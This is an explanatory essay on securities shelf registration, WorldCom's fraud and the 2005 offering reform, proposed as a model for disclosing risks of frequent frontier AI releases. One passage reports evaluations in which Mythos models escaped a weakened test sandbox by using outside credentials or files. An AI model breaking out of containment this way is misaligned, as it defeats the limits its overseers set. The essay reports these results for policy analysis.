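# Shelf registration and automatic effectiveness in securities law as a model for frequent AI model releases

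## How a securities offering is registered, and why frequent AI releases raise the same problem

Under United States securities law, shelf registration lets a company file one general disclosure document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, and then sell stocks or bonds under it for several years. Each sale needs only a short supplement, whereas companies previously had to file a full registration for every offering. Since 2005, the largest companies have not had to wait for the SEC either, because their general document takes legal effect as soon as they file it. Developers of the most capable AI models now release new ones every few weeks, usually with a long document on each model's risks. A similar procedure is one way they could disclose those risks without starting over each time.

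### One bond offering, from filing to sale

Suppose a manufacturer wants to borrow $500 million by selling ten-year bonds to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it cannot sell any of them until a registration statement for those bonds has taken effect. This is a disclosure document that the company files with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, which goes to investors and covers the business and its risks, the managers, the audited accounts and the terms of the bonds. Section 6(a) of the Act, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933*, requires the company, its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its controller and a majority of its board to sign the registration statement.

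The SEC's staff may or may not then review the filing. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the Division of Corporation Finance selects offerings for review using criteria it does not disclose. A review may cover the whole document, only the financial statements, or a single issue. Many reviews end without comments. If something looks unclear or missing, the staff send the company comments, and the company replies by letter and, if necessary, amends the filing. The staff may then send more comments. Once the company has resolved them all, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective, and the staff post a notice of effectiveness on the SEC's public filing system. The company may then sell the bonds. It settles the interest rate with its underwriters (the banks that buy the bonds and resell them), and investors get a final prospectus that includes the price.

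The time this takes varies a good deal. Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*, a guide to mergers with listed shell companies, gives 27 calendar days for the first comments and typically up to two weeks for each amended version. Two rounds would take about six weeks, not counting the time the company takes to respond. A plain bond issue by an established company may well move faster, especially if the staff choose not to review it.

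The statute itself sets a shorter wait. Under Section 8(a), a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing. Companies normally prevent this with a delaying amendment, which Mondaq defines as a statement that the filing will take effect only when the SEC declares it effective. They do so because they do not want to sell under a document that the staff are still questioning. During the federal government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Division was closed and could not declare filings effective, so companies could drop the delaying amendment and let the 20 days run. Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business* reports that the staff let those filings take effect on schedule after returning to work. Gibson Dunn's *Post-Shutdown Guidance for Registration Statements* records that the staff also reminded companies that the liability and anti-fraud rules still applied to them.

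That reminder matters because the staff never vouch for a filing. They check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether the bonds are a good investment. Prospectuses carry a notice that no regulator has approved the securities or confirmed that the document is truthful. The plain-English version that the SEC (2025) accepts from Canadian companies also states that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense.

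The threat of a lawsuit, chiefly under Section 11 of the Act, backs the statements in the document. Section 11, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets anyone who acquired the security sue if the registration statement, when it became effective, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that it needed. (A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.) The buyer can sue the company, everyone who signed, the directors, the underwriters, and accountants or other experts for the parts they certified. In most cases the buyer doesn't have to show reliance on the error, or even that he or she read the document.

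Directors, underwriters and experts are not liable if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements, which is why they carry out due diligence before an offering. The company has no such defense, so it is liable even for a careful and honest mistake. Damages are limited to the investor's loss on the security. An investor who paid $1,000 for a bond at issue and sold it for $900 before suing can recover at most $100, less any part of the fall that the defendants can show had another cause, such as a general rise in interest rates.

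### Filing the same facts again

A registration statement takes effect only for the securities it specifies. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a Section 11 plaintiff must have bought shares traceable to the registration statement they claim is misleading. If the manufacturer wants to sell another $500 million of bonds in the spring, the autumn filing does not cover them, so without a special rule the manufacturer has to register again.

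But by then investors already have most of what the new document would contain. A second statute, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, requires public companies to keep reporting even when they are not selling securities. They file an annual report with audited accounts (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a current report when something important happens, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive (Form 8-K). SEC staff review these filings too, and according to the SEC, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires them to review every reporting company at least once every three years.

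So a company that sells bonds four times a year would describe the same factories, lawsuits and accounts four times, adding only a few new pages each time on the amount, interest rate, maturity and use of the money. It would also wait four times, and the market could move during each wait. If rates rise by a quarter of a percentage point, a $500 million bond costs the company an extra $1.25 million a year, or $12.5 million over ten years. Rates might just as well fall, but the company can't choose the day it sells. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Shelf Help* (2026) describes the attraction of shelf registration as letting a company register in advance and go to market when conditions are favorable.

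### Model releases in the autumn of 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems (frontier models), have been releasing models more often than any bond issuer could have made offerings before shelf registration. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic replaced the ten-week-old 5.1 versions of its two top models, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counted it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, and it replaced Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced on October 1. The testing firm Artificial Analysis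 (2026) wrote in the headline of its article on Neon that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

Releases were also frequent before the autumn. By early September Google had shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), though it had not yet released the flagship it had promised for June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 followed 21 days later, on June 30, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed 24 days after that, on July 24.

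Competition gives developers something like a market window. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September and that by mid-November Anthropic had passed it on some coding tests and Google on a general index, at a lower price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* addresses both points with higher scores and a 20% price cut. If each release had needed a six-week review like the one sketched above, examiners would have had Google's four Gemini 4 models under review at the same time.

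### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's report on one model's abilities, testing, and safeguards. Developers usually publish it on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted users. The card groups its tests under seven headings, including cyberattack skills, behavior as an autonomous agent, and alignment, which concerns whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. Google splits this material between a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

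A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models, and it stays in force from one release to the next. Anthropic has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to test models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. Its Frontier Compliance Framework records how it meets legal duties, including those under California's SB 53, which requires both a published framework and a report on each new model. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These thresholds carry over between models, and Anthropic uses a model's card to report where that model falls. In the September card, it placed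 Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

The AI releases clearly resemble the manufacturer's bonds, and their documents also repeat earlier material. Writing again as thezvi, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training section of the next card, released in November, had not meaningfully changed. Anthropic had written its argument about alignment risk as a list of changes to an earlier argument, leaving five of the eight main claims as they were. Mowshowitz thought this was more or less unavoidable with such frequent releases, but worried that an argument updated in small steps could stay in use after it had stopped being plausible, because each step seems too minor to overturn it. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* similarly describes Neon's protections against severe misuse as being at the level of those for Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier model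 in the family.

The likeness is limited because a new model may differ from the last one in exactly the respects that matter for risk, whereas a second bond from the same manufacturer leaves the manufacturer much as it was. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The change was an improvement, but a reader who took the 5.1 figure as a guide to 5.2 would have expected a rate about seven times too high, and could not have foreseen the drop from the version numbers.

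### Shorter documents and no wait

Under shelf registration, the largest companies need only a short document for each sale, and no regulator has to act before the sale. These are separate benefits, though they are easy to confuse. An AI version could offer either without the other, and each would have to be justified with different facts.

A supplement can be short without harming the reader if the information it omits is still true and available elsewhere. The manufacturer's annual and quarterly reports provide that information. An AI developer would need an up-to-date safety framework and body of earlier test results, along with a reliable way to tell which results still hold for the new model. The sandbox figures suggest that determining which results still hold is the difficult part.

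Removing the wait for outside review before release makes sense if that review finds little, or if other checks would catch the same errors, such as the threat of liability, underwriters' diligence or a record of honest filing. Shortening the documents does not provide any of these checks, and either change can be made without the other. Companies that let the 20 days run during the 2025 shutdown could file full-length registration statements and have them take effect without an examiner's review. Conversely, companies too small to qualify for automatic effectiveness commonly use short-form registration but still wait for the SEC to declare their filings effective.

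An episode from November 2026 suggests what a reviewer might add. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not double the company's pace of AI research and so did not cross a threshold in its framework. thezvi objected that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which includes a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an amended registration statement for its own stock that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two positions can be reconciled, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Still, an examiner reviewing the card would have had an obvious comment to send. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR, did see the model before release, but such testers advise the developer and have no power to hold a release back.

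Both benefits concern disclosure and its timing, and neither settles whether a model is safe to release. Similarly, an effective registration does not make a bond sound, and the manufacturer may sell bonds that are quite likely to default if it discloses that risk. This is tolerable because buyers bear most of the loss, and they can read the warning and demand a higher interest rate or walk away. Someone harmed by a weapon made with a model's help has had no such choice. The September card states that Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A reader can accept this and still disagree with Anthropic about whether the safeguards on the public version were enough to justify releasing it.

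## 1966 to 2004: shelf registration, its savings and its weaker checks

Congress passed the two main securities statutes in an awkward order, creating the registration system in 1933 and adding regular reporting a year later. Greene, in *The Securities Act and the Exchange Act*, writes that the two operated separately for a long time. Companies, underwriters and lawyers prepared a long prospectus for each sale, even when the market already had the information, and SEC staff reviewed each one closely.

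In 1966 Milton Cohen, a lawyer who had worked at the SEC, criticized this arrangement in a Harvard Law Review article, "Truth in Securities Revisited". He pointed out that the disclosure rules would have looked quite different if Congress had passed the Acts in the opposite order, or as a single law. Congress would have started with companies that report continuously, and then asked what more a buyer needs to know when one of them sells new securities. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Revisiting “Truth in Securities Revisited”* (2024), Cohen saw the existing rules as more an accident of history than a design, and wanted the SEC to put more weight on periodic reports and less on registration statements. *Reform of Securities Laws* traces the article to recommendations in the SEC's own Special Study, so the idea came partly from inside the agency.

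Periodic reports were much worse than prospectuses. *SEC Disclosure Requirements in 1960* (Phillips 2002) describes enormous disparities in the early 1960s in what companies had to disclose, how soon, how widely the information circulated and how the staff reviewed it. Companies also had less reason to be careful with a periodic report, because it carried lighter liability and no underwriter checked it. The SEC therefore had to improve annual reports before it could let companies refer investors to them, and it was still adopting major revisions to Form 10-K in September 1980.

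In the meantime, the SEC tried out shorter registration forms. In 1967 it introduced Form S-7 for established companies. Another short form, S-16, went further by relying on reports a company had already filed for most of the substance. From 1978, large companies could use it to sell new securities faster. The complete system followed in 1982. The law professor J. Robert Brown describes Cohen's article as the system's intellectual underpinning.

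### The efficient-market premise

The SEC's *Adoption of Integrated Disclosure System* (1982) replaced the earlier short forms with Forms S-1, S-2 and S-3. A company that had been reporting for less than three years had to use Form S-1 and put everything in the prospectus. After three years it could use Form S-2 and give investors a shorter prospectus along with its annual report. Form S-3 required the least, because the prospectus could cover little more than the offering and refer to the company's periodic reports for the rest, and nobody had to deliver those reports to investors.

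The SEC openly based Form S-3 on the efficient market theory, which holds that the price of an actively traded security already reflects what the public knows about it. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example files a quarterly report that shows falling orders. Analysts read it, some of their clients sell, and the share price drops. Someone who buys new shares from the company a month later pays the lower price, even without having read the report. Describing the falling orders again in a prospectus would add nothing that the price didn't already reflect. But no earlier report could have contained the terms of the new offering, and the SEC required them in every prospectus.

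This reasoning works only for companies that enough people watch. The SEC meant Form S-3 for companies that professional analysts follow widely. It accepted various evidence of a following, such as a substantial value of shares held by the public or a credit rating on the company's debt. A small company could file equally honest reports and still not qualify, because fewer people would read them.

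The argument also has a gap, which became important later. It justifies letting a company avoid repeating information to investors, but it doesn't show that the information is true. Analysts rely heavily on the company's own figures, so the price will reflect those figures even if they are false. The SEC guarded against this by leaving liability unchanged. Whichever form a company used, its registration statement had to include the same information, either written out or incorporated by reference. If a company incorporated a false annual report into a Form S-3, investors could therefore sue the company, its directors and its underwriters under Section 11, just as if the report had been printed in the prospectus.

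### How a shelf worked in 1983

The SEC adopted Rule 415, the shelf registration rule, as an experiment, in the same release as Form S-3. It had published a revised draft the previous August (SEC, 1981). The rule took effect on March 16, 1982, and was due to expire that December. In September the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to extend it through 1983, saying they had too little experience with it to draw conclusions. Barbara Thomas dissented, and in *Rule 415*, a speech to the Women in Syndicate Association, she remarked on how rarely the Commission divided (Thomas, 1982). The Commission made the rule permanent in November 1983, but only for large firms (Kidwell, Marr and Thompson, 1984, *SEC Rule 415*). Other companies could still use a shelf for a few traditional purposes, such as dividend reinvestment plans.

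Under the permanent rule, a company that qualified for Form S-3 could register as much as it reasonably expected to sell within two years. Suppose in January 1984 the manufacturer expects to borrow $2 billion over that period. It files one Form S-3 for the whole amount. The base prospectus describes in general terms the kinds of bonds it may sell, but leaves out the amount, interest rate and maturity of each issue. The registration statement incorporates the company's latest annual report, and every periodic report it files afterwards until it finishes selling, to cover its business and accounts. The company also undertakes to amend the filing if something fundamental changes.

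SEC staff may review this filing, and the company waits for them to declare it effective. After that it can sell without asking again. In April, when interest rates dip, the treasurer calls several underwriters, takes the best offer and sells $500 million of bonds the same day. A prospectus supplement gives the terms of this sale, which is called a takedown. Before the next takedown, in August, the company files a new quarterly report, which automatically becomes part of the registration statement, so nobody has to rewrite the base prospectus. The SEC wrote in the Federal Register (1997) that this process lets larger companies take securities off the shelf "without further staff review when market conditions are right".

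The shelf therefore shortened the documents and let companies make every sale after the first without waiting for the staff. The only wait left was for the base filing, and the SEC (2005) later removed that wait for the largest companies. In 1992 the SEC had already stopped requiring companies to divide the registered amount among types of securities, so a company could choose between stocks and bonds as late as the day of sale.

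### Hours instead of weeks

Underwriters had commercial reasons to dislike a rule that let companies make them bid against each other by telephone. They also had a legal reason, because Section 11 made them liable for errors in the registration statement unless they had investigated reasonably. They had weeks to investigate before a conventional offering, while the company drafted its prospectus, but a bank selling bonds in a takedown might have only a few hours, and the company had written most of the text months earlier.

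*In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004), a federal court ruling on bonds that WorldCom sold from the shelf, reviews this dispute in some detail. Underwriters told the SEC that they could not afford to investigate a company before they knew they would get its business, and that they might have no time to do it afterward. A company in a hurry might also prefer the bank that asked the fewest questions. In June 1983, SEC Commissioner Thomas wrote that market observers overwhelmingly agreed about the lack of time. Thomas thought the problem had begun with the 1978 changes to Form S-16 and that Rule 415 was making it worse.

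Companies answered that the accuracy of a registration statement was mainly their own responsibility, and that they were indemnifying the underwriters anyway. This is a weak answer, because Congress made underwriters liable so that someone other than the company would have a strong reason to check what it said.

Some underwriters wanted immunity for the contents of reports that a company incorporated by reference. The SEC refused and instead adopted Rule 176, which lists circumstances that bear on whether an investigation was reasonable. They include the type of company and security, how far the person could reasonably rely on officers and employees who should have known the facts, how much information about the company was available, and whether the person had any responsibility for an incorporated document when the company filed it. A bank selling highly rated bonds for a well-known company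 could therefore argue that it needed to do less than a bank selling shares in an obscure one. But the SEC insisted that the rule did not change the duty to investigate. An underwriter could use different methods if they were equally thorough, and it could always refuse to proceed with an offering until it had finished investigating.

The SEC suggested that underwriters investigate companies in advance, an approach known as continuous due diligence. A bank that hoped to sell a company's bonds would read each periodic report as it came out, follow analysts' reports, and attend the company's meetings with analysts. By 1983 the SEC had noticed and approved of other techniques. A company could name one law firm to act for whichever underwriters it eventually chose, so that the firm could keep investigating while the banks were still competing. Prospective underwriters could also help draft the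 company's annual and quarterly reports, or meet its managers shortly after it released quarterly earnings.

This deals with the shortage of time reasonably well. If the important facts are in the periodic reports, the right time to check them is when the company writes the reports, and a bank that checked them then may need only a short update on the day of the sale. It is less convincing about who would pay, because five banks might follow a company for a year when only one of them could win the sale, at a thin margin. It also depends on the company's cooperation, and Thomas had predicted that companies would use competition among banks to defeat reasonable requests for information.

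Later commentators mostly sided with the pessimists. Cote quotes the law professor Frank Partnoy, who wrote in 2001 that disinterested advance investigation was "the exception not the rule" for shelf offerings. John Coffee reported in 1997 that many people thought serious investigation was impossible in the time available and wanted liability reduced accordingly. Donald Langevoort saw a strong practical case for holding underwriters liable only if they had been reckless. In 1998 the SEC proposed adding six recommended practices for fast offerings to Rule 176, but it never adopted them. The statute did not change, so underwriters still faced the 1933 standard of liability even though they had less time to investigate under the 1983 shelf rule.

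### What companies saved

Supporters of Rule 415 expected it to save money in several ways. Companies would pay less for printing, filing and legal work. They could also choose when to sell, whereas before the rule they had to wait at least 48 hours after deciding to offer shares. Supporters also expected underwriters to compete harder.

Kidwell and colleagues compared industrial and utility bonds sold from the shelf with similar bonds sold conventionally. The shelf issues cost companies 30 to 40 basis points less (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Nearly all of the saving came from investors accepting a lower yield. On the manufacturer's $500 million bond, it would be $1.5 million to $2 million a year. Rogowski and Sorensen found similar savings. None of these researchers determined the cause.

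Wayne Marr, one of Kidwell's co-authors, looked for the cause of the savings after moving to the SEC. His study, *Explaining the Savings From Rule 415* (SEC, 1984), covers 111 industrial bonds sold between March 1982 and June 1983, 83 of them from the shelf. On average, the shelf bonds yielded 39 basis points less than the others, relative to Treasury bonds of the same maturity. When Marr adjusted for credit rating, issue size, market conditions and certain terms of the bonds, the difference fell to about 20 basis points.

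Marr had also written to the shelf companies to ask how many underwriters had bid, and got answers for 65 issues. In 38 of these, the company had negotiated with one bank, much as it would have done without the shelf. In the other 27, it had held an auction, usually by telephone, with two to nine bidders. The negotiated issues showed no saving in yield over conventional offerings. Issues with two or three bids saved 28 basis points, and issues with four or more saved 49. Once Marr accounted for the number of bids, shelf registration no longer made a significant difference to yield.

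The saving in yield seems to have come from competition between banks, which the shelf helped by making auctions quick and cheap. A company that filed a shelf registration and went to its usual bank saved some paperwork and gained flexibility, but it did not borrow at a lower rate. I would be careful with the exact figures.

Only 12 issues drew four or more bids, and the differences between the groups of shelf issues were not statistically significant. Securities from companies that attracted many bidders may also have been easier to sell for reasons that a credit rating doesn't capture.

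For shares, the fullest early figures are in the SEC's *Rule 415 and Equity Markets* (1984), also by Marr, which extended an earlier memo by Marr and Sanjai Bhagat from 19 shelf offerings to 93. It covered 344 share offerings by companies on the New York and American stock exchanges between March 1982 and December 1983. Marr counted as costs the underwriters' commission, the company's own expenses, and any discount of the offering price below the last market price. Shelf offerings cost about 13% less than comparable conventional ones when a group of banks shared the sale, and about 51% less when a single bank handled it. On an average offering of $58.8 million, the savings were roughly $370,000 and $800,000, respectively.

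Yet companies used the shelf for only 27% of the share offerings in Marr's sample, compared with three quarters of the bonds. Many investment bankers warned that shares waiting on the shelf would depress the price of those already trading, an effect known as an overhang. Marr found no sign of this. Share prices fell by an average of 1.29% around the announcement of a shelf offering and 1.37% around that of a conventional one. But the companies with most reason to fear an overhang had probably avoided shelf offerings of shares, so we can infer little about them from this result. Bankers also argued that a conventional offering came with more marketing and price support, and that companies which shopped around would have to start paying for advice they had been getting free.

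Among industrial companies selling shares, those that used the shelf made larger offerings on average ($62 million against $44 million), and the company-specific part of their share-price variance was about a third lower. Marr adjusted for both differences, but this could not account for differences that were not measured. Denis (1993), in *The Costs of Equity Issues Since Rule 415*, concluded that the apparent saving in underwriters' fees came from selection. Companies that chose the shelf would have paid lower fees under either procedure, and a typical company could not cut its fees by switching.

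If Denis is right, shelf registration saved a typical company nothing in fees on share offerings. That finding covers only fees, so companies may still have gained from better timing or a smaller discount. Later data from an SEC advisory committee showed that Form S-3 share offerings cost less in every size group, mainly because companies could sell from the shelf at the market price, while other offerings sold at a discount. Grouping offerings by size would not remove the kind of selection Denis described. For bonds, about half of the raw 39-point difference remained after Marr's adjustments, and it went to companies that held auctions.

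The bond studies also bear on the due diligence argument. If investors had thought that hurried investigations made shelf bonds riskier, they should have demanded higher yields, but they accepted lower ones. This is fair evidence that investors in 1982 and 1983 weren't worried. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, because a sample of 111 bonds over 16 months could easily contain no serious fraud.

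### WorldCom

WorldCom was the second-largest telecommunications company in the world, and just the kind of company that the SEC had designed Form S-3 for. Many analysts followed it, and its bonds had investment-grade ratings. In April 2000 it filed a shelf registration for up to $15 billion of debt, and in May it sold about $5 billion of bonds. In May 2001 it sold another $11.9 billion under a shelf prospectus, then the largest public debt offering in American history. The registration statement for the 2001 sale incorporated the annual report for 2000 and a Form 8-K of April 26, 2001, which contained first-quarter results.

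Those results were false. WorldCom's largest expense was its line costs, mainly what it paid to carry traffic over other companies' networks, and investors watched these costs as a share of revenue. On Friday, April 20, a manager ordered a $771 million cut in the line costs on the books. By the following Tuesday, staff had spread the cut across the business units. WorldCom then counted the money as capital expenditure, which a company charges against its profits over several years. The Form 8-K reported line costs of $4.1 billion, though an internal budget had projected $4.65 billion. The prospectus supplement for the bonds followed 18 days later.

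J.P. Morgan and Salomon Smith Barney led the sale, and the other underwriters relied on their investigation. Between April 19 and May 16, the two banks sent WorldCom a list of questions and held a few telephone calls with its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. They also read board minutes, SEC filings, press releases and a credit agreement. Sullivan told them there was nothing else material to disclose. Andersen, which did not know about the transfers, said it had no accounting concerns. By comparison, the underwriters in an earlier case, who won without a trial, had held more than twenty meetings with managers and questioned many suppliers, customers and distributors.

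The banks had reasons to press harder. In February several of them had lowered their internal credit ratings for WorldCom. WorldCom then told them that only banks that joined its new credit line could help sell the bonds, and J.P. Morgan joined while quietly buying protection against a WorldCom default. Bankers also noticed that Andersen's comfort letter, in which an auditor describes its limited review of unaudited figures, was weaker than the previous year's. Andersen no longer stated that it knew of no changes needed to meet accounting rules. A Salomon banker thought this important to understand but advised against being "too vocal", because WorldCom was "a bear to deal with". Thomas had predicted something very close to this in 1983.

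The fraud lasted until the spring of 2002, when WorldCom's internal auditors heard a colleague use the unfamiliar term "prepaid capacity" and began asking what it meant. One of them found the transfers within hours. In June WorldCom announced that it had misstated more than $3.8 billion of costs, and in July it filed for bankruptcy. Its eventual restatement contained about $76 billion of adjustments.

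### What underwriters may rely on

Bond investors sued the underwriters, who asked Cote to rule in their favor without a trial. The underwriters argued that they could rely on Andersen for all the accounts unless they had clear notice of an accounting problem. In December 2004 Cote refused, giving different reasons for the figures Andersen had audited and those it had not.

Andersen had audited the annual accounts, and the statute treats an auditor as an expert. An underwriter may rely on an expert's work if it has no reasonable ground to doubt that work. It loses this protection if there is a red flag, which is any information that would make a prudent person doubt the figures. The investors pointed out that WorldCom reported much lower line costs, as a share of revenue, than AT&T and Sprint did in the same fiercely competitive market. The underwriters replied that these ratios were public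 and that nobody had announced a suspicion of fraud. This is more or less the efficient-market premise again, since it treats the lack of public suspicion as a check on the accounts. Cote held that public knowledge of the difference did not excuse underwriters from applying their own expertise to it, and left it to a jury to decide whether the difference was a red flag. Cote sided with the underwriters on the heavy personal debts of WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, which depended on the share price, holding that they did not by themselves give the banks reason to think the accounts were false.

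Andersen had reviewed but not audited the quarterly figures, which included the $771 million. A review is much less thorough than an audit, and the SEC had said in 1979 that underwriters could not treat a review as an expert's opinion, so they had to investigate these figures themselves. Cote accepted that a comfort letter was important evidence of a reasonable investigation but held that it was not enough on its own. Underwriters did not have to audit the company again, and they would not be liable if they investigated reasonably and still missed a fraud. But they could not skip the investigation and argue afterwards that it would have found nothing.

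Neither shelf registration nor Rule 176 helped the banks much. Cote found that the new rules had changed how and when underwriters investigate, but not the standard they must meet. The banks also claimed to have practiced continuous due diligence, because two of them had worked on other WorldCom deals in late 2000. Cote left that claim for trial, but the banks settled, so no jury ruled on it. Citigroup, which owned Salomon Smith Barney, had already agreed to pay $2.575 billion. *Breaking The Banks* (Litigation 2005) puts the total settlement at $6.1 billion.

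### One false report in every later sale

The shelf does not fully explain WorldCom's fraud. A company that falsifies its quarterly results would presumably print the same figures in a full-length prospectus, and WorldCom hid the transfers from its own auditor. More time might not have helped the banks either, since WorldCom's internal auditors found nothing wrong in an audit of its capital spending that ended around January 2002. But they found the transfers quickly a few months later, once someone had asked about an odd phrase, and the underwriters had asked very few questions of that kind.

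Shelf registration changed how an error spreads. Incorporation by reference put the false April figures into the bond documents without anyone having to copy them. If WorldCom had sold bonds every month for the rest of 2001, the same figures would have been part of each sale, even if each new supplement gave an accurate interest rate and maturity. When a company writes a new prospectus for each offering, underwriters and lawyers at least go through the whole text again, and one of them may catch what the others missed. With a shelf, every later sale depends on how carefully the underlying report was checked. This makes that report the best place to concentrate checking, as the SEC had argued, but it also makes a failure there much more damaging.

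The same would be true of AI documents that build on earlier ones, such as Anthropic's argument about alignment risk. Even a careful account of everything that had changed since the earlier version would not reveal an error carried over from it.

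## 2005: automatic effectiveness for well-known seasoned issuers

If every sale from a shelf depends on the company's periodic reports, the SEC can concentrate on those reports and do less at each sale. In 1996 an advisory committee recommended roughly this under the name "company registration", in which regulation would apply to the company instead of each transaction. The SEC proposed new offering rules in 1998, but many commenters wanted to keep the advantages of the existing system. The SEC therefore made mostly incremental changes in its 2005 reform, which took effect on December 1 of that year, but it did remove the one remaining point at which the largest companies had to wait for its staff.

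The SEC had published the proposal in November 2004, a month before Cote ruled on WorldCom. The SEC was willing to rely more on periodic reports because it and Congress had tightened the requirements for them since 2002. Senior managers had to certify their companies' reports, and companies had to maintain and evaluate internal controls and file current reports on more events, and sooner. The 2005 rules also required annual reports to include a "risk factors" section on the main risks of investing in the company. Companies must update that section in their quarterly reports when the risks change materially.

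### The size test

The SEC calls the companies that benefit most from the reform well-known seasoned issuers, or WKSIs. A company can qualify by having a public float of at least $700 million, which is the worldwide market value of its common shares, excluding those held by affiliates such as a controlling shareholder. It can also qualify by having sold at least $1 billion of registered non-convertible securities, other than common stock, for cash in the past three years. These are mostly bonds that holders cannot exchange for shares. Either way, the company must also meet the conditions for Form S-3, which include a year of reporting to the SEC and filing on time, and must not be an "ineligible issuer", a status that mostly reflects missing reports or past misconduct.

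The SEC used the float as a stand-in for how closely the market watches a company. Its economists studied 12,551 registered offerings from 1997 to 2004. Before an offering, an average of 12 brokerage analysts followed each company worth more than $700 million. Institutions owned about half of these companies' shares, and nearly $52 million of their stock traded each day. In 2004 the companies that would have qualified as WKSIs made up about 30% of listed companies but 95% of the value of the US stock market.

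The bond test mainly helps companies with no publicly traded shares. In the SEC's data, companies that met it had issued no debt rated below investment grade, and their bonds yielded 19 basis points less than those of less frequent issuers. Companies often sell bonds privately and later swap them for registered ones, but the SEC does not count these swaps toward the $1 billion minimum because it wanted to favor companies that sell under the Securities Act's liability rules from the start. A company that qualifies only through its bonds can generally use the new procedure only for more securities of that kind, unless its float is at least $75 million.

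All of this is decent evidence that people pay attention to these companies, but not that their accounts are true. Form S-3 had the same gap in 1982. WorldCom would have passed the size test in May 2001 based solely on the $5 billion of bonds it had sold a year earlier. Some commenters on the proposal thought $700 million was too high and others wanted extra conditions, but the SEC noted that none of them supplied data. It kept both figures and directed its staff to conduct a study after three years.

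The figures are the same today, although a 2026 SEC proposal would drop them, according to the agency's fact sheet *Registered Offering Reform*. Clifford Chance's *SEC Proposes to Expand Eligibility for Key Registered Offering Accommodations* (2026) reports that about 36% of reporting companies qualified as WKSIs in 2024.

### Losing the status

A company tests its own status about once a year, when it files a shelf registration statement and then at each annual update, normally the filing of its annual report. It can calculate its float using the market value on a date within 60 days of the test. Suppose a company with few bonds has a float of $800 million when it files its annual report in February. If its share price halves in June, it is still a WKSI until the following February. If it fails the test then, it has to move to a form for which it still qualifies, usually an ordinary Form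 S-3 for a stated amount of securities. The SEC chose annual testing after companies and banks asked for more certainty.

A company that files its annual report late loses its status as a well-known seasoned issuer at once. The due date becomes the test date, and the company fails the test because its reports are not up to date.

An ineligible issuer cannot be a WKSI, however large it is. Under Rule 405, a company is ineligible if it has not filed all the reports due in the past 12 months, apart from a few kinds of current report. It is also ineligible if in the past three years it was a shell company, a blank check company (one formed to buy a business it has not yet named) or an issuer of penny stock. A bankruptcy petition within the past three years generally disqualifies a company too, until it emerges from bankruptcy and files an annual report with audited accounts.

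The remaining grounds mostly concern misconduct. A company is ineligible for three years if a court convicts it, or a business that was its subsidiary at the time, of certain crimes. Under a 2009 SEC staff answer reproduced by PwC, convictions by foreign courts also count. The same three-year period applies if a government action ends in an order that finds a violation of the anti-fraud rules or forbids future ones, even if the company agreed to the order in a settlement. The SEC can also disqualify a company by challenging one of its registration statements in a formal proceeding. The SEC can waive ineligibility for good cause.

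The misconduct grounds apply only after an authority has acted. They do not exclude a company whose accounting fraud has not been discovered, and a restatement or private lawsuit alone does not trigger them. They therefore work better as a penalty than as a way to screen companies. The penalty is also limited, because a company that loses WKSI status may still qualify for ordinary shelf registration.

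### Taking effect on filing

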